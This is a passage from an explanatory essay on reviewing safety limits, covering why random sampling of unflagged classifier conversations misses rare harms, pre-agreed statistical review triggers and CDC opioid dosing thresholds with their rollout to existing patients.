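Reading a random sample of the conversations that a classifier didn't flag is a poor way to check for missed cases when the harm is rare. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations from different users and find nobody in danger, the rate could still be 0.1% under the 3/*n* rule, which would be 900,000 people among 900 million users. Reviewers will find more missed cases by reading conversations just below the cut-off and those where a second, independent program gives a different result. Random sampling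 is much more informative for *flagged* conversations, because false alarms are common enough to count.

### What should trigger a review

The people responsible for a limit should agree on what will trigger a review before anyone uses the system, since afterwards there will always be a reason to wait another month. For example, a committee that accepts harm in 5% of patients could agree to meet whenever 16 or more of the latest 200 are harmed. If the true rate is exactly 5%, this happens by chance about 4% of the time. With 200 new patients every month, the committee would hold at least one unnecessary meeting in about four years out of ten. If the true rate has doubled to 10%, there is roughly an 85% chance that the committee would meet in the first month.

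Other triggers don't need statistics:

- One death or other grave event of a kind that the tests didn't cover.
- A change in who uses the system, such as opening it to teenagers.
- A new version of the model, the classifier or the unit of measurement, as with hydromorphone.
- Another organisation adopting the number for a purpose of its own.
- A fixed date, even if nothing seems wrong.

The fourth trigger is easy to overlook because the people who chose the number may not hear about it. The CDC could not stop a pharmacy chain from using 50 MME for acute pain, but whoever publishes a limit can state which patients and decisions it covers, and ask organisations that adopt it to report the results. The fixed date helps because the other triggers rely on somebody noticing a problem. The CDC took six years to replace its 2016 figures, and more than three of those years passed after its own authors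 had objected to how others were using the figures.

Reviewers also have to decide how to treat patients already under the old limit. Tightening a ceiling for new patients only requires doctors to be more careful about starting treatment, but applying it at once to existing patients can cause the kind of harm that followed rapid opioid tapers. Unless the old limit is causing immediate danger, it is safer to apply the new one to new patients first and let existing patients move towards it gradually, with someone checking on them at each step.
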